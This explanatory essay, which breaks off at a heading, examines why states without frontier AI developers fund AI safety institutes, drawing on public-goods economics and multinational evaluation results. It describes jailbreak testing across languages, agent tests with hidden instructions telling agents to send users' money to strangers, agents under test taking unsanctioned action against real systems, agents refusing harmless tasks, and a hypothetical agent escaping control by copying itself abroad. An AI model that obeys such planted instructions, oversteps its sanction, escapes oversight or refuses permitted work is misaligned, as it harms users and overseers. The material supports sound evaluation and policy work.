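# Why states without frontier AI developers fund AI safety institutes

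## The institutes, and which states count as having no frontier developer

An AI safety institute is a publicly funded body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, researches their risks and advises its government about them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments met to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI. More than ten governments now have such a body, though the names vary and keep changing. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the American change as a pivot away from "safety".

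Those two countries have a clear reason to run an institute, since leading laboratories work there. Most of the other governments host no company that builds the most capable models. Their citizens largely use systems that foreign firms design and train, their ministers cannot license those firms, and much of what a public tester learns about a model's dangers helps other countries as much as its own. It is therefore not obvious why such a government should pay for an institute. The answer depends on what the institutes do and which states lack a frontier developer, and official descriptions are a poor guide to either.

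### What an institute does

Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes in October 2024, when there were few others. They described a common type of institute, a technical body inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. Its main work was testing, but it also did research, contributed to standards and exchanged methods with its counterparts abroad.

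Their comparison is now out of date, but the part about power still holds. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, as of 30 July 2026. Of these, only the European Union's AI Office can act on what it finds. When he signed an agreement with his Canadian counterparts in July 2026, Myuhng-Joo Kim, who directs the South Korean institute, said it sees itself "not as a regulator but as a sherpa", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026).

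The work of Canada's institute is fairly typical. The federal government launched it on 12 November 2024 within its industry department. A dedicated office there oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Most of the research happens outside that office. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research organisation that already ran the country's AI research strategy, funds academics to pursue their own questions. The National Research Council, the government's laboratory service, carries out projects the government requests.

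The Canadian projects vary widely in subject. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, lists ten short grants on topics such as misinformation, one longer project on synthetic content in the justice system and another on dialect bias in language models. It also lists thirteen government-directed projects, which include deepfake detection, robot safety, the risks of autonomous AI agents and new benchmarks. Only the work on agents and benchmarks comes close to what the British institute is known for. Frontier testing seems to have come later in Canada. An expert told Schwab and colleagues in a 2026 interview that the National Research Council had recently advertised for a frontier-model evaluation function.

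Of an institute's functions, outsiders most easily overrate its role in standards. An institute can develop tests and publish guidance, but it usually does not write the national standard. In Canada, the Standards Council of Canada does that work and has its own AI programme. An institute can contribute methods that standards writers may adopt, and the Canadian and Korean institutes have agreed to support common guidelines for evaluating frontier AI on that basis.

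### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it will do, and how well its safeguards hold. In outline it goes like this:

1. The evaluators choose a harm and ask how a model might contribute to it. "Could this model help a person without training to break into a hospital network?" is a question a test can answer. "Is it safe?" is not.
2. They get hold of the model.
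3. They build tasks whose results they can score, such as expert exam questions, a simulated network to attack, or a conversation in which someone tries to extract forbidden advice.
4. They try to draw out the model's best performance, with better instructions, software tools and repeated attempts, and sometimes with the safeguards switched off. A lazy tester makes a dangerous model look harmless.
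5. They run each task many times, because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time, and compare the result with a baseline. In a human uplift test, the baseline is a group of people who attempt the same task without the model.
6. They report to the developer, the government or the public, with enough detail for others to judge the result. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute published advice on this last step in July 2026.

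Evaluations include capability tests, which measure what a model can do; red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system to find weaknesses; and controllability tests, which check whether an operator can stop or override it. Governments are much more willing to call for testing than to specify how to do it. Schwab and colleagues found human uplift testing in only two places in their sample, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the British institute's account of its own methods. Testing also carries risks, and they note that in July 2026 the British institute disclosed nineteen occasions, across ten evaluation runs, on which AI agents under test took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

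The hard part for a state without a developer is getting access to the model, which it can do in three ways. Any government can open an ordinary customer account, but this lets it test only the finished product with the company's safeguards in place. If the developer has published the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), the model is *open-weight*, and an institute can download it, run it on its own machines and remove the safeguards without permission. Everyone else can do the same from the day the parameters are published. *Pre-deployment access* is permission from a developer to test a model before its public release, and it is the only route that lets a government learn of a problem before the public encounters it. This access depends on developers' goodwill. Even in Britain, Schwab and colleagues observe, the institute tests the models that companies choose to submit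 and has no statutory mandate. When Canada launched its institute, a senior official told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that Ottawa had not yet decided whether to seek access before release.

### Where the line falls

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. This definition is too vague for deciding which countries have a frontier developer, because governments would like their own leading companies to qualify. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of frontier developers, sets a numerical threshold. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model on which others build products) trained using more than 10^26 operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic.

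Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as having no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had trained a model at or above that threshold by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates. They draw this distinction because a government without such a company cannot regulate at the point where a model's capabilities develop.

The line has two weaknesses. Compute is a loose proxy for capability, since a clever team can get more out of fewer operations. The line is also fixed while the frontier moves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the training of AI models, estimates that Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to cross 10^26 operations. It projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Between those dates, a country could gain a developer that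 meets the definition of "frontier" but whose models trail the best by a wide margin. The line still separates countries reasonably well in 2026, but it will need raising.

Sources also disagree about who has crossed the threshold. South Korea's AI law, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on high-performance models, and The Asia Business Daily reports that the implementing decree uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Yet *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that week, nearly a year after Grok-3's release, that the Korean government believed no existing model anywhere met the criteria. The government may have relied on official figures for training compute, which developers rarely publish, whereas Epoch AI estimates them. Estimates are the better guide to which states host a developer, because a company may have trained a model above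 the threshold without publishing its compute.

Canada and France are the boundary cases. Toronto's Cohere and Paris's Mistral AI both train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both below the line on estimated compute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2026) claims that the country hosts "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world", but a few paragraphs earlier it refers only to "a foundation model firm". The second description is safer, because the strategy cites no measure of compute or capability for the first. The government has since acquired a stake in the company, which BetaKit's *Q&A* with the AI minister in November 2026 also called a frontier developer.

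More important for the question of motive, hosting Cohere gives Canada little control over the AI systems that worry it, because other companies own them. Parliament can legislate for Cohere, and the Canadian institute has a memorandum of understanding with the company on safety research and testing. But Canada's strategy relies on working with frontier companies and international partners to protect against cyber and national security threats from advanced AI.

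**South Korea** is trying to gain a frontier developer of its own. Its government runs a competition to build a domestic foundation model, and in August 2026 it cut the field to teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, dropping the startup Motif Technologies despite its strong results on global benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Korea still has no frontier developer, according to both the estimates that Schwab and colleagues use and the government's own account.

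A rough calculation points the same way for one of the models. SK Telecom's A.X K1, from January 2026, has 519 billion parameters and learned from about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the main run needed at most

6 × (5.19 × 10^11) × 10^13 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations,

which is under a third of the threshold. The real figure is lower, because A.X K1 is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. California's law also counts later rounds of training, but these would have had to consume more than twice as much as the main run to make up the gap. The Korean teams have newer models, so this settles nothing about them. It does suggest that a sovereign model programme can be large by national standards and still fall well short.

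The United Kingdom is hard to classify for a different reason. Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the Gemini models, is based in London, but its parent company has its headquarters in California. Britain therefore has no frontier developer by the headquarters test, and Schwab and colleagues include it in their sample. That classification leaves out too much to explain why states fund institutes, because having a leading laboratory in its capital gives the British government people to recruit, access to executives and an industry at stake, none of which Singapore or Kenya can match. Britain is more useful as a comparator. If an institute in a country without such a laboratory does the same work as the British one, a domestic laboratory cannot be the reason it does that work.

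That leaves Canada, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, France and Germany. None of them has a frontier developer in 2026, and each has an institute, at least on paper.

### Eight institutes

| State | Founding date | Host body | Legal basis | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | Funding research on AI risks; joint testing with other institutes |
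| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation of an existing centre | Testing methods, including tests across languages |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming; coordination among ministries |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government decision, then the AI law in force since January 2026 | Safety and trust assessments |
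| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | Testing advanced AI; advice to ministers and regulators |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Part of a government programme | Research through a network of universities and institutes |
| France | January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Government decision; no new legal entity | Coordinating existing state evaluators |
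| Germany | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; no enforcement powers | Unclear |

Germany's row is nearly empty because there is little evidence that it has an institute. Schwab and colleagues list a German institute among the bodies set up without enforcement powers, but Germany is not named in its own right as a founding member of the international network of institutes. It is also unclear whether the body they mean tests frontier models.

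The rest of the table shows that only Korea's institute has a legal foundation, which the country's AI law provides. Governments created the others without such a law, and a later government could close or rename most of them without a vote in parliament. France went furthest in avoiding a new organisation. Its institute links the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and other state laboratories that already did related work.

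Sources conflict on the Canadian institute's name. Schwab and colleagues report that Canada has renamed it the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, but the Canadian government's strategy of June 2026 and its agreement with Korea in July both use "Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" or its short form. So does the British government's announcement of 13 October, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) also uses the old name in reporting the minister's 3 December announcement of new cybersecurity research at the institute. The supposed new name closely resembles the one that the international network adopted in December 2025, so the two were most likely confused. "Canadian AI Safety Institute" remains correct, though its abbreviation, CAISI, is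 the same as the US centre's.

### The Network, and Kenya's place in it

The institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Governments agreed to form it at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and launched it in San Francisco that November. The Canadian briefing note of 2025 lists ten members: Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. They run joint tests, compare methods and divide up research. Singapore and the UK have led evaluations of models in several languages, to which Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Canada and Australia lead the work on AI-generated content and published a research agenda for it in July 2025. The members settled priorities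 and governance at a meeting in Vancouver and published joint test results at the Paris summit in February 2025.

The evidence does not support the claim, often made by citing Kenya, that even a lower-income country sees a national interest in having an AI safety institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reported in August 2025 that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office, nine months after Kenya became a founding member of the Network. Several had computer incident response teams, which deal with hacking and similar emergencies, but only 26.8 per cent of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Founding an African institute was one of the paper's five proposals.

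A year later the situation had not obviously changed. Kenya is not among the eleven jurisdictions where Schwab and colleagues found an evaluation body. They record a body only if a law or policy document names it, so they could have missed a small unit inside a ministry. But a national commitment to an institute would normally appear in such a document.

Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya has provisions in all four areas of AI governance they examined, but none in binding law. The most ambitious are in the AI Bill of 2026, which would require providers to assess the risks of their models and would have a regulator accredit private AI auditors. Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of July 2026. Even if it does, accrediting private auditors would not give Kenya a public laboratory that tests frontier models.

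As far as anyone can tell, Kenya has not yet set up an institute, so there is no institute funding to explain. Somebody pays for Kenyan officials to take part in the Network, but it is unclear whether that is the treasury or a foreign donor. The Network did not require members to have an institute when they joined. South Korea's opened days after the San Francisco launch, France set one up two months after it, and Australia announced one a year after it. Kenya's membership can therefore be evidence of why a state wants to join the Network, but not of why a state would fund safety testing.

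## Why a small state might be expected to let others pay

Kenya joined the Network without building an institute, and Canada, Singapore and the others could have done the same and relied on other countries' testing. Suppose testers in London find that a few odd sentences get a popular chatbot to explain how to culture a dangerous bacterium, and the developer then fixes the model. The fix protects Canadians as well as Britons, at no cost to Canadian taxpayers.

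Economists call such a benefit a public good. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) tried to explain why the larger members of NATO, the Western military alliance, spent a greater share of their income on defence than the smaller ones. They counted a good as public if nobody could practicably shut out those who had not paid, or if one more member could enjoy it at little or no extra cost. The repaired chatbot meets both conditions. Enjoying a public good while others pay for it is called free-riding. Olson had already made the argument about individuals, and the 1966 paper extended it to states.

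Writers on AI have since borrowed this argument. According to a footnote in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), AI safety "may be underfunded by default" because it is a public good, and a jointly funded international research project could be a remedy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the temptation to free-ride on others' safety investments among the obstacles to cooperation. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues are more cautious in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), and ask whether the framework helps with advanced AI at all. The answer depends on the details of the original argument.

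### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

Olson and Zeckhauser assume that each state pursues its own interest and decides what to buy after seeing what its allies provide. In their example, two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, face the same costs, but Big Atlantis values every extra unit of defence more. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and each unit costs 10.

| Unit of defence | Worth to Big Atlantis | Worth to Little Atlantis | Worth to both together |
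|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 2nd | 28 | 14 | 42 |
| 3rd | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 4th | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Without an alliance, Big Atlantis would buy three units of defence and Little Atlantis two. Once they are allies, each benefits from what the other buys. Big Atlantis still wants three units in total, and buys them. A fourth would cost Little Atlantis 10 and be worth only 4 to it, so it buys nothing and still gets a third of the total benefit. The fourth unit would be worth 12 to the two countries together, more than it costs, but neither buys it. So the small ally pays too little relative to what it gets, and the alliance as a whole buys too little defence.

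Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that the small ally will usually pay something, but less than its share. Big Atlantis has less left for everything else after paying for defence, so it is keener to economise, while Little Atlantis has money to spare and may want a bit more protection. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, prefer to call paying less than one's share an "easy ride", since a free ride implies paying nothing. A small state with a very small AI safety institute may therefore be behaving as the theory predicts.

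Olson and Zeckhauser tested their prediction on NATO's budgets for 1964. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Britain 7.0, Canada 4.4 and Luxembourg 1.7. Across fourteen members, larger economies tended to spend a larger share, with many exceptions. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Income per head does not explain the pattern, since Canada ranked second in income per head but eighth in defence effort. They found a similar correlation, 0.40, between the size of 97 United Nations members and how fully they paid their assessed contributions.

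Olson and Zeckhauser say that small allies' low contributions are "securely grounded in their national interests", and that lecturing them is therefore pointless. Threats from large allies also achieve little, because a large country values the good more and so hurts itself more than the small one by withholding its contribution. Britain would have the same problem if it tried to make Canada pay for testing by threatening to stop its own.

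### The sum for Canada

Canada has about 0.5 per cent of the world's people. Suppose Ottawa spends an amount *C* on testing, and the resulting benefit, worth *V* in total, spreads evenly over everyone alive. Canadians then receive 0.005 × *V*. They recover their outlay only if

0.005 × *V* > *C*, which means *V* / *C* > 1 / 0.005 = 200.

C$10 million of testing would have to produce C$2 billion in benefits worldwide for Canadians alone to break even, because C$1.99 billion of those benefits would go to people elsewhere. A project with worldwide benefits of fifty times its cost would be a very good use of money for humanity but still a net loss for Canada.

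A return of 200 to one is conceivable for this kind of work. If an AI disaster would cost C$1 trillion, testing that cut its probability by 0.2 percentage points would have an expected value of C$2 billion. People who think such a disaster is fairly likely and testing is effective could conclude that Canada should pay even for a purely global benefit. The harder obstacle, which also stopped Little Atlantis, is that the calculation has to count only what Canadian money adds to the testing that Britain, the United States and the developers do anyway, and they probably do the most valuable tests first.

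The figure of 200 also assumes that everyone gets an equal share of the benefit. Canada produces roughly 2 per cent of the world's output, so if the benefit is mostly economic damage avoided, and that damage is proportional to output, the required return drops to about 50. A country whose banks and hospitals rely heavily on AI also has more to lose than one where few people use it. Attitudes differ too. Olson and Zeckhauser note that of two allies with equal incomes, the one more worried about the common enemy will pay more, and will even pay more than its share of the benefit.

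The equal-share figure varies widely among countries without a frontier developer. It is over 1,300 for Singapore, which has about six million people, and under 6 for India, which has nearly 18 per cent of humanity. Smallness is therefore not a reason for India to avoid spending, though it may have other reasons.

### How contributions add up

In the Atlantis example, a unit of defence counts the same whoever buys it. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist, pointed out that contributions to a public good can also combine in other ways. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to an article of two years earlier, writes *x* for what each member contributes and *X* for the amount that everyone gets. His three rules, with an AI example for each, are:

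- *Sum*: *X* is the total of all the contributions. Coverage of languages in safety testing works roughly like this. The three languages that Canada contributed to the Network's joint tests added to what Singapore and Britain had covered.
- *Best shot*: *X* equals the largest single contribution. A published test result is close to this, because what the world knows about a model's dangers depends mostly on the most thorough test anyone has published.
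- *Weakest link*: *X* equals the smallest contribution. Containing an incident is closer to this. If an AI agent escapes its operator's control and copies itself to rented servers abroad, it can survive in whichever country is worst at finding it and shutting it down.

Suppose three countries make efforts of 8, 2 and 1, and the last raises its effort from 1 to 2. Under the sum rule, the result rises from 11 to 12. Under best shot, it stays at 8, so the extra effort achieves nothing. Under weakest link, it doubles from 1 to 2.

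Free-riding is most tempting when the largest single contribution determines the outcome (the "best shot" case). It is hardly possible when the smallest contribution does (the "weakest link" case), because nobody else's effort can make up for a missing one. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found this order in the experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, though they also observe that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. Their subjects were not governments, so the ordering probably carries over to governments better than the amounts do. Sandler (2006) shows that the way contributions combine also changes the policy conclusions for sharing the costs of alliances, for counter-terrorism and for curbing the spread of weapons.

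The best-shot case, in which only the best contribution counts, weakens a small state's reason to fund an institute, because testing is the institute's main work. If the British institute has published a careful evaluation of a model's ability to attack computer networks, a Canadian repeat adds little. An independent repeat can catch errors caused by chance or a lazy tester, but the second test is worth less than the first, and a fifth is worth very little. A small institute can avoid this by testing something that nobody else tests, which moves its work back towards the sum rule, under which every contribution adds to the total.

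Containment is, up to a point, a better argument for spending at home. A state that neglects it endangers its neighbours and itself, and no foreign laboratory can make up for that. But finding and shutting down a runaway agent is a job for incident response teams, police and regulators. The weakest-link argument therefore supports funding them first, and funding an institute only to advise them on what to look for.

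### Spending that also buys something for the payer

In the NATO figures for 1964, Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the fourteen members but spent 7.7 per cent of its national product on defence, a larger share than any member except the United States. It was also mobilising troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser use the Angolan war to show that an army can both serve a purely national goal and add to the alliance's strength. They say free-riding becomes less severe when members get private benefits of this kind. They even suggest that some mistrust among allies may increase an alliance's forces, because members who fear each other arm for their own reasons.

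Cornes and Sandler turned this observation into a general model of what economists call joint products. One purchase yields two things, a private benefit that only the buyer enjoys and a public benefit that everyone enjoys. If a unit of spending produces *β* units of the private benefit and *γ* units of the public one, the buyer keeps spending until

price = *β* × (value to the buyer of a unit of private benefit) + *γ* × (value to the buyer of a unit of public benefit).

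If *β* is zero, the equation describes Little Atlantis, which compares the price only with its own small gain from the shared good. A positive *β* can change the decision. Suppose that C$10 million of Canadian testing does the world C$1 billion of good. Canada's equal share of that is C$5 million, which is less than the testing costs. If the same spending also gives Canada something worth more than C$5 million that nobody else gets, Ottawa should pay, and the rest of the world gets C$995 million of benefit for free.

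The model also allows a state to spend more when others spend more. This can happen when the private and public benefits are complements, meaning that the state values its private benefit more as the shared good grows. AI testing might work this way. A few Canadian officials who understand evaluations are more useful to their ministers when Britain publishes fifty evaluations than when it publishes two. If so, the growth of the British institute is a reason for Canada to hire those officials, whereas under the pure public-good account it is a reason not to.

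Cornes and Sandler again draw their evidence from NATO, reporting work by Sandler and James Murdoch. Sandler and Murdoch argued that the 1966 model fitted the alliance in the 1960s, when it relied on nuclear deterrence that protected every member equally. In 1973, by their account, NATO moved to "flexible response", a doctrine under which the European allies had to be ready to fight with conventional forces on their own soil. They expected allies to become less ready to cut their budgets when others raised theirs, and tests on nine members strongly supported this. Spending within the same alliance can therefore stop being a pure public good when its purpose changes, and calling an institute's work "AI safety" does not establish which kind of spending it is.

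Two questions follow for anyone who claims that a state has a national interest in its institute.

1. Does the benefit stay in the country? If it spreads to everyone, it belongs on the public side of the equation, where Canada's share is tiny.
2. Could the country have had it without its own institute? In Cornes and Sandler's model, the buyer gets the private benefit only through the purchase that also yields the public one. Where there is a cheaper way to get it, the benefit does not explain the purchase.

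Portugal's troops in Angola pass both tests, since the war served a Portuguese aim and no ally was going to fight it for Portugal. A published report on a flaw in a foreign chatbot fails the first. Grants to Canadian academics pass the first because the salaries stay in Canada, but alone they fail the second, since the government could pay the same people through its ordinary research councils. Cornes and Sandler did not propose these tests, which extend their model from alliances, savings and fisheries to AI. The tests are only as good as the model's fit to this new case.

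### Where the model may not fit

Olson and Zeckhauser give each country a single set of preferences, but government decisions involve people with different aims. An industry minister may want something to announce at a summit, officials may copy a British programme they admire, and the treasury may approve it because the sum is small. Any of these could produce an institute without anyone asking whether the benefit to Canadians covers the cost.

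A government is more likely to contribute without calculating whether it could leave the cost to others when the sum is small. Canada's defence budget in 1964 was about US$1.7 billion in the money of the time, and cabinets argue about amounts like that. An AI safety institute costs a tiny fraction of a modern defence budget, and it is hard to believe that anyone in Ottawa worked out whether the worldwide benefit was 50 or 200 times the cost. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed something similar in NATO's shared depots and pipelines, where the total bill was small and a minor ally could gain prestige for little money by offering to pay a larger percentage. Smaller members paid more of these costs relative to their incomes than large ones did. Prestige was probably not the main reason, since the allies had negotiated fixed percentages and the host countries kept the facilities.

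The theory also predicts that large states will spend a greater share of their income on testing than small ones do. Britain and the United States founded their institutes first, but only their budgets can show whether they spend proportionally more. Even a large American budget would be weak confirmation, because the United States hosts most of the leading developers and has its own reasons to test their models.

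A more basic problem is that the theory can explain almost any pattern of spending after the fact. In Olson and Zeckhauser's argument, a "large" state is one that places a high value on the good, so if Singapore spends a lot, one can conclude that it must value safety highly. The joint-product model is even more flexible, because one can always assume a private benefit big enough to explain the spending. To avoid circular reasoning, a claim about motive needs evidence that the benefit exists, such as a test that only the national institute could run or a decision that its advice changed.

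## Protecting people at home from systems built abroad

Canada's government argues that its institute gives Canadians an economic benefit that people elsewhere don't get. In the national strategy of June 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada argues that people and firms will not adopt a technology they consider dangerous. It expects that if the government makes AI safer and shows Canadians that it has, they will use AI more and the country will be richer.

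The strategy describes Canada as a country that helped invent modern AI but has been slow to use it. An international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems and 44th on AI training and literacy. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. Only 12 per cent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants 60 per cent to have adopted it by 2034. To reach that target, it plans an expanded institute that publishes its evaluations, new privacy and online safety laws, and a certification programme for trustworthy products.

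If this argument holds, Canada has little reason to free-ride. A repaired chatbot protects people everywhere, but most of the extra income from Canadian firms' use of AI stays in Canada. In the strategy, the government hopes for nearly C$200 billion in additional output and promises C$50 million to expand the institute. The institute would have to produce only one part in 4,000 of that gain to match its cost, which is much easier than the 200-to-one return that a purely global benefit would need.

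Protecting people at home is worthwhile even if it has no effect on AI adoption. A foreign developer has the most reason to test its model in the languages and under the laws of its largest markets, so Canadians, Koreans and Kenyans may use the model in conditions the developer has not tested.

### What a foreign tester misses

Language is the easiest of these conditions to test, and the Network has tested it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports an exercise led by Singapore's institute, which tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

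The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some asked for help with violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of intellectual property or the exposure of private information. Others were jailbreaks, which try to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran all the prompts, and a third AI model graded each answer as acceptable or not. People at the participating institutes then graded the answers in their own languages, and their grades overrode the AI's when the two differed.

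On average across the languages, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, and all stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. English did worse than some other languages on privacy. The gap was much wider for jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. The Korean institute found 127 attacks whose outcome differed between Korean and English, of which 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English.

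The Korean government has an obvious interest in that result, but a developer that closes the gap also protects people elsewhere, because anyone with a translation tool can attack a model in Korean. The benefit is more local when a developer fixes nonsensical answers to innocent questions, which were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

The grading better shows why a country might need its own testers. The AI grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. One prompt asked whether someone could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man at a given address. The model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the answer because it was factual and carried a warning, so a laboratory that relied on this grader and had no Japanese speakers would have recorded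 the answer as safe. The human grader rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

Laws also differ between countries. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers based on the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts no longer made sense. One prompt meant to test copyright infringement concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The Canadian testers advised the Network to consider national context when choosing prompts.

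These results have large caveats. Vij and colleagues say the exercise was mainly about developing a common method, and they report a single run per language with few human graders. The two models were well behind the frontier by the time the results appeared. The Canadian testers found no significant gap between Cantonese and English, but they used only 148 prompts and did not test jailbreaking, where the other languages did worst. However, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that Singapore's 2025 red-teaming challenge, with ten Asia-Pacific languages and nine countries, also produced more successful attacks in regional languages than in English.

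The language argument is therefore strong for Japan and Korea, and moderate for Canada, which has French, Indigenous languages and large immigrant communities to serve. It is much weaker for Australia, where most people use AI in English, the language that developers test most.

### From chatbots to agents

English had a smaller advantage when the Network tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part exercise in which Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

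In Singapore's part of the testing, two agents attempted 156 simulated tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file or web page containing a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were harmless but vague or careless, such as a request to post a set of messages, one of which contained a password. Human graders decided whether the agent had behaved safely.

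The agents passed far less often than the chatbots had, though this comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks. The larger agent passed about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. The two agents together did slightly better in English, passing about 40 per cent of tasks, but only the larger agent had this advantage, and results in the other languages followed no consistent pattern.

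An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not work the tools, so a failure did not always mean danger. About 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English went wrong in execution. Because the pass rate mixes caution, competence and safety, a government should not read 23 per cent as the chance that an agent behaves well. The samples were also small, with two percentage points amounting to about three tasks.

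If language matters less for agents, the local interest lies more in where people use them. Singapore and Korea followed up with a joint test, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which involved no attacker. It gave agents 12 routine tasks, including the paperwork for a new employee, and checked whether they passed information to people who should not have it. A hospital or ministry that buys a foreign agent runs this risk, and the developer cannot fully test for it in advance because it does not know which files the buyer will connect.

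In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary of the Network's July meeting in Seoul, Singapore's institute argues for testing the whole system that people use, not only the model inside it. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in 2025, had already matched companies that deploy generative AI with specialist testing firms. A state without a developer cannot change how a model is trained, but it can decide what its own agencies buy, which records an agent may open and when a person must approve an action. Canada, for example, will have to test whether AI systems inside government perform equally well in English and French, as its strategy promises.

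It is less clear that each country needs a laboratory to do so. In the language exercise, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, and Australia and Japan each repeated the tests in only one language. Most of the others supplied people who could translate and grade. Universities have such people, and the Japanese prompts came from a public research body, the National Institute of Informatics.

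### Harms that are local to begin with

Kenya's part in the same exercise shows the drawback of supplying only people. Kenyan participants graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) reports that they did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation, and classes the arrangement as "extractive collaboration". In the later exercise on agents, Kenya contributed ten of the 156 tasks, on fraud such as phishing and impersonation.

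Segun and colleagues make a broader case for countries setting their own questions in a 2025 paper on an African agenda for AI safety. They argue that debates led by a few rich countries concentrate on the technical dangers of frontier models and may overlook the harms Africans are most likely to face. In Ghana, fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and ask for mobile money. In Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. A credit-scoring system can shut out people who earn their income from informal trade because it has no record of them. Segun and colleagues propose early-warning tests in more than 25 African languages.

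British laboratories are unlikely to test whether a chatbot writes convincing mobile-money scams in Twi unless somebody asks them to, and Ghanaians would gain most from the results.

However, the paper is a weaker argument for a national institute than it first appears, for two reasons. First, it proposes an African institute that would serve many countries. That is sensible, since Kiswahili and Hausa cross borders and the continent is short of the computing power that large evaluations need, but it implies that Kenya alone has too little reason to build one. Second, some of the harms come from African governments themselves. The paper cites activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe who fear that facial recognition will be used against the opposition. An institute that answers to a minister is poorly placed to protect people from police under the same minister.

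### Three cases from 2026

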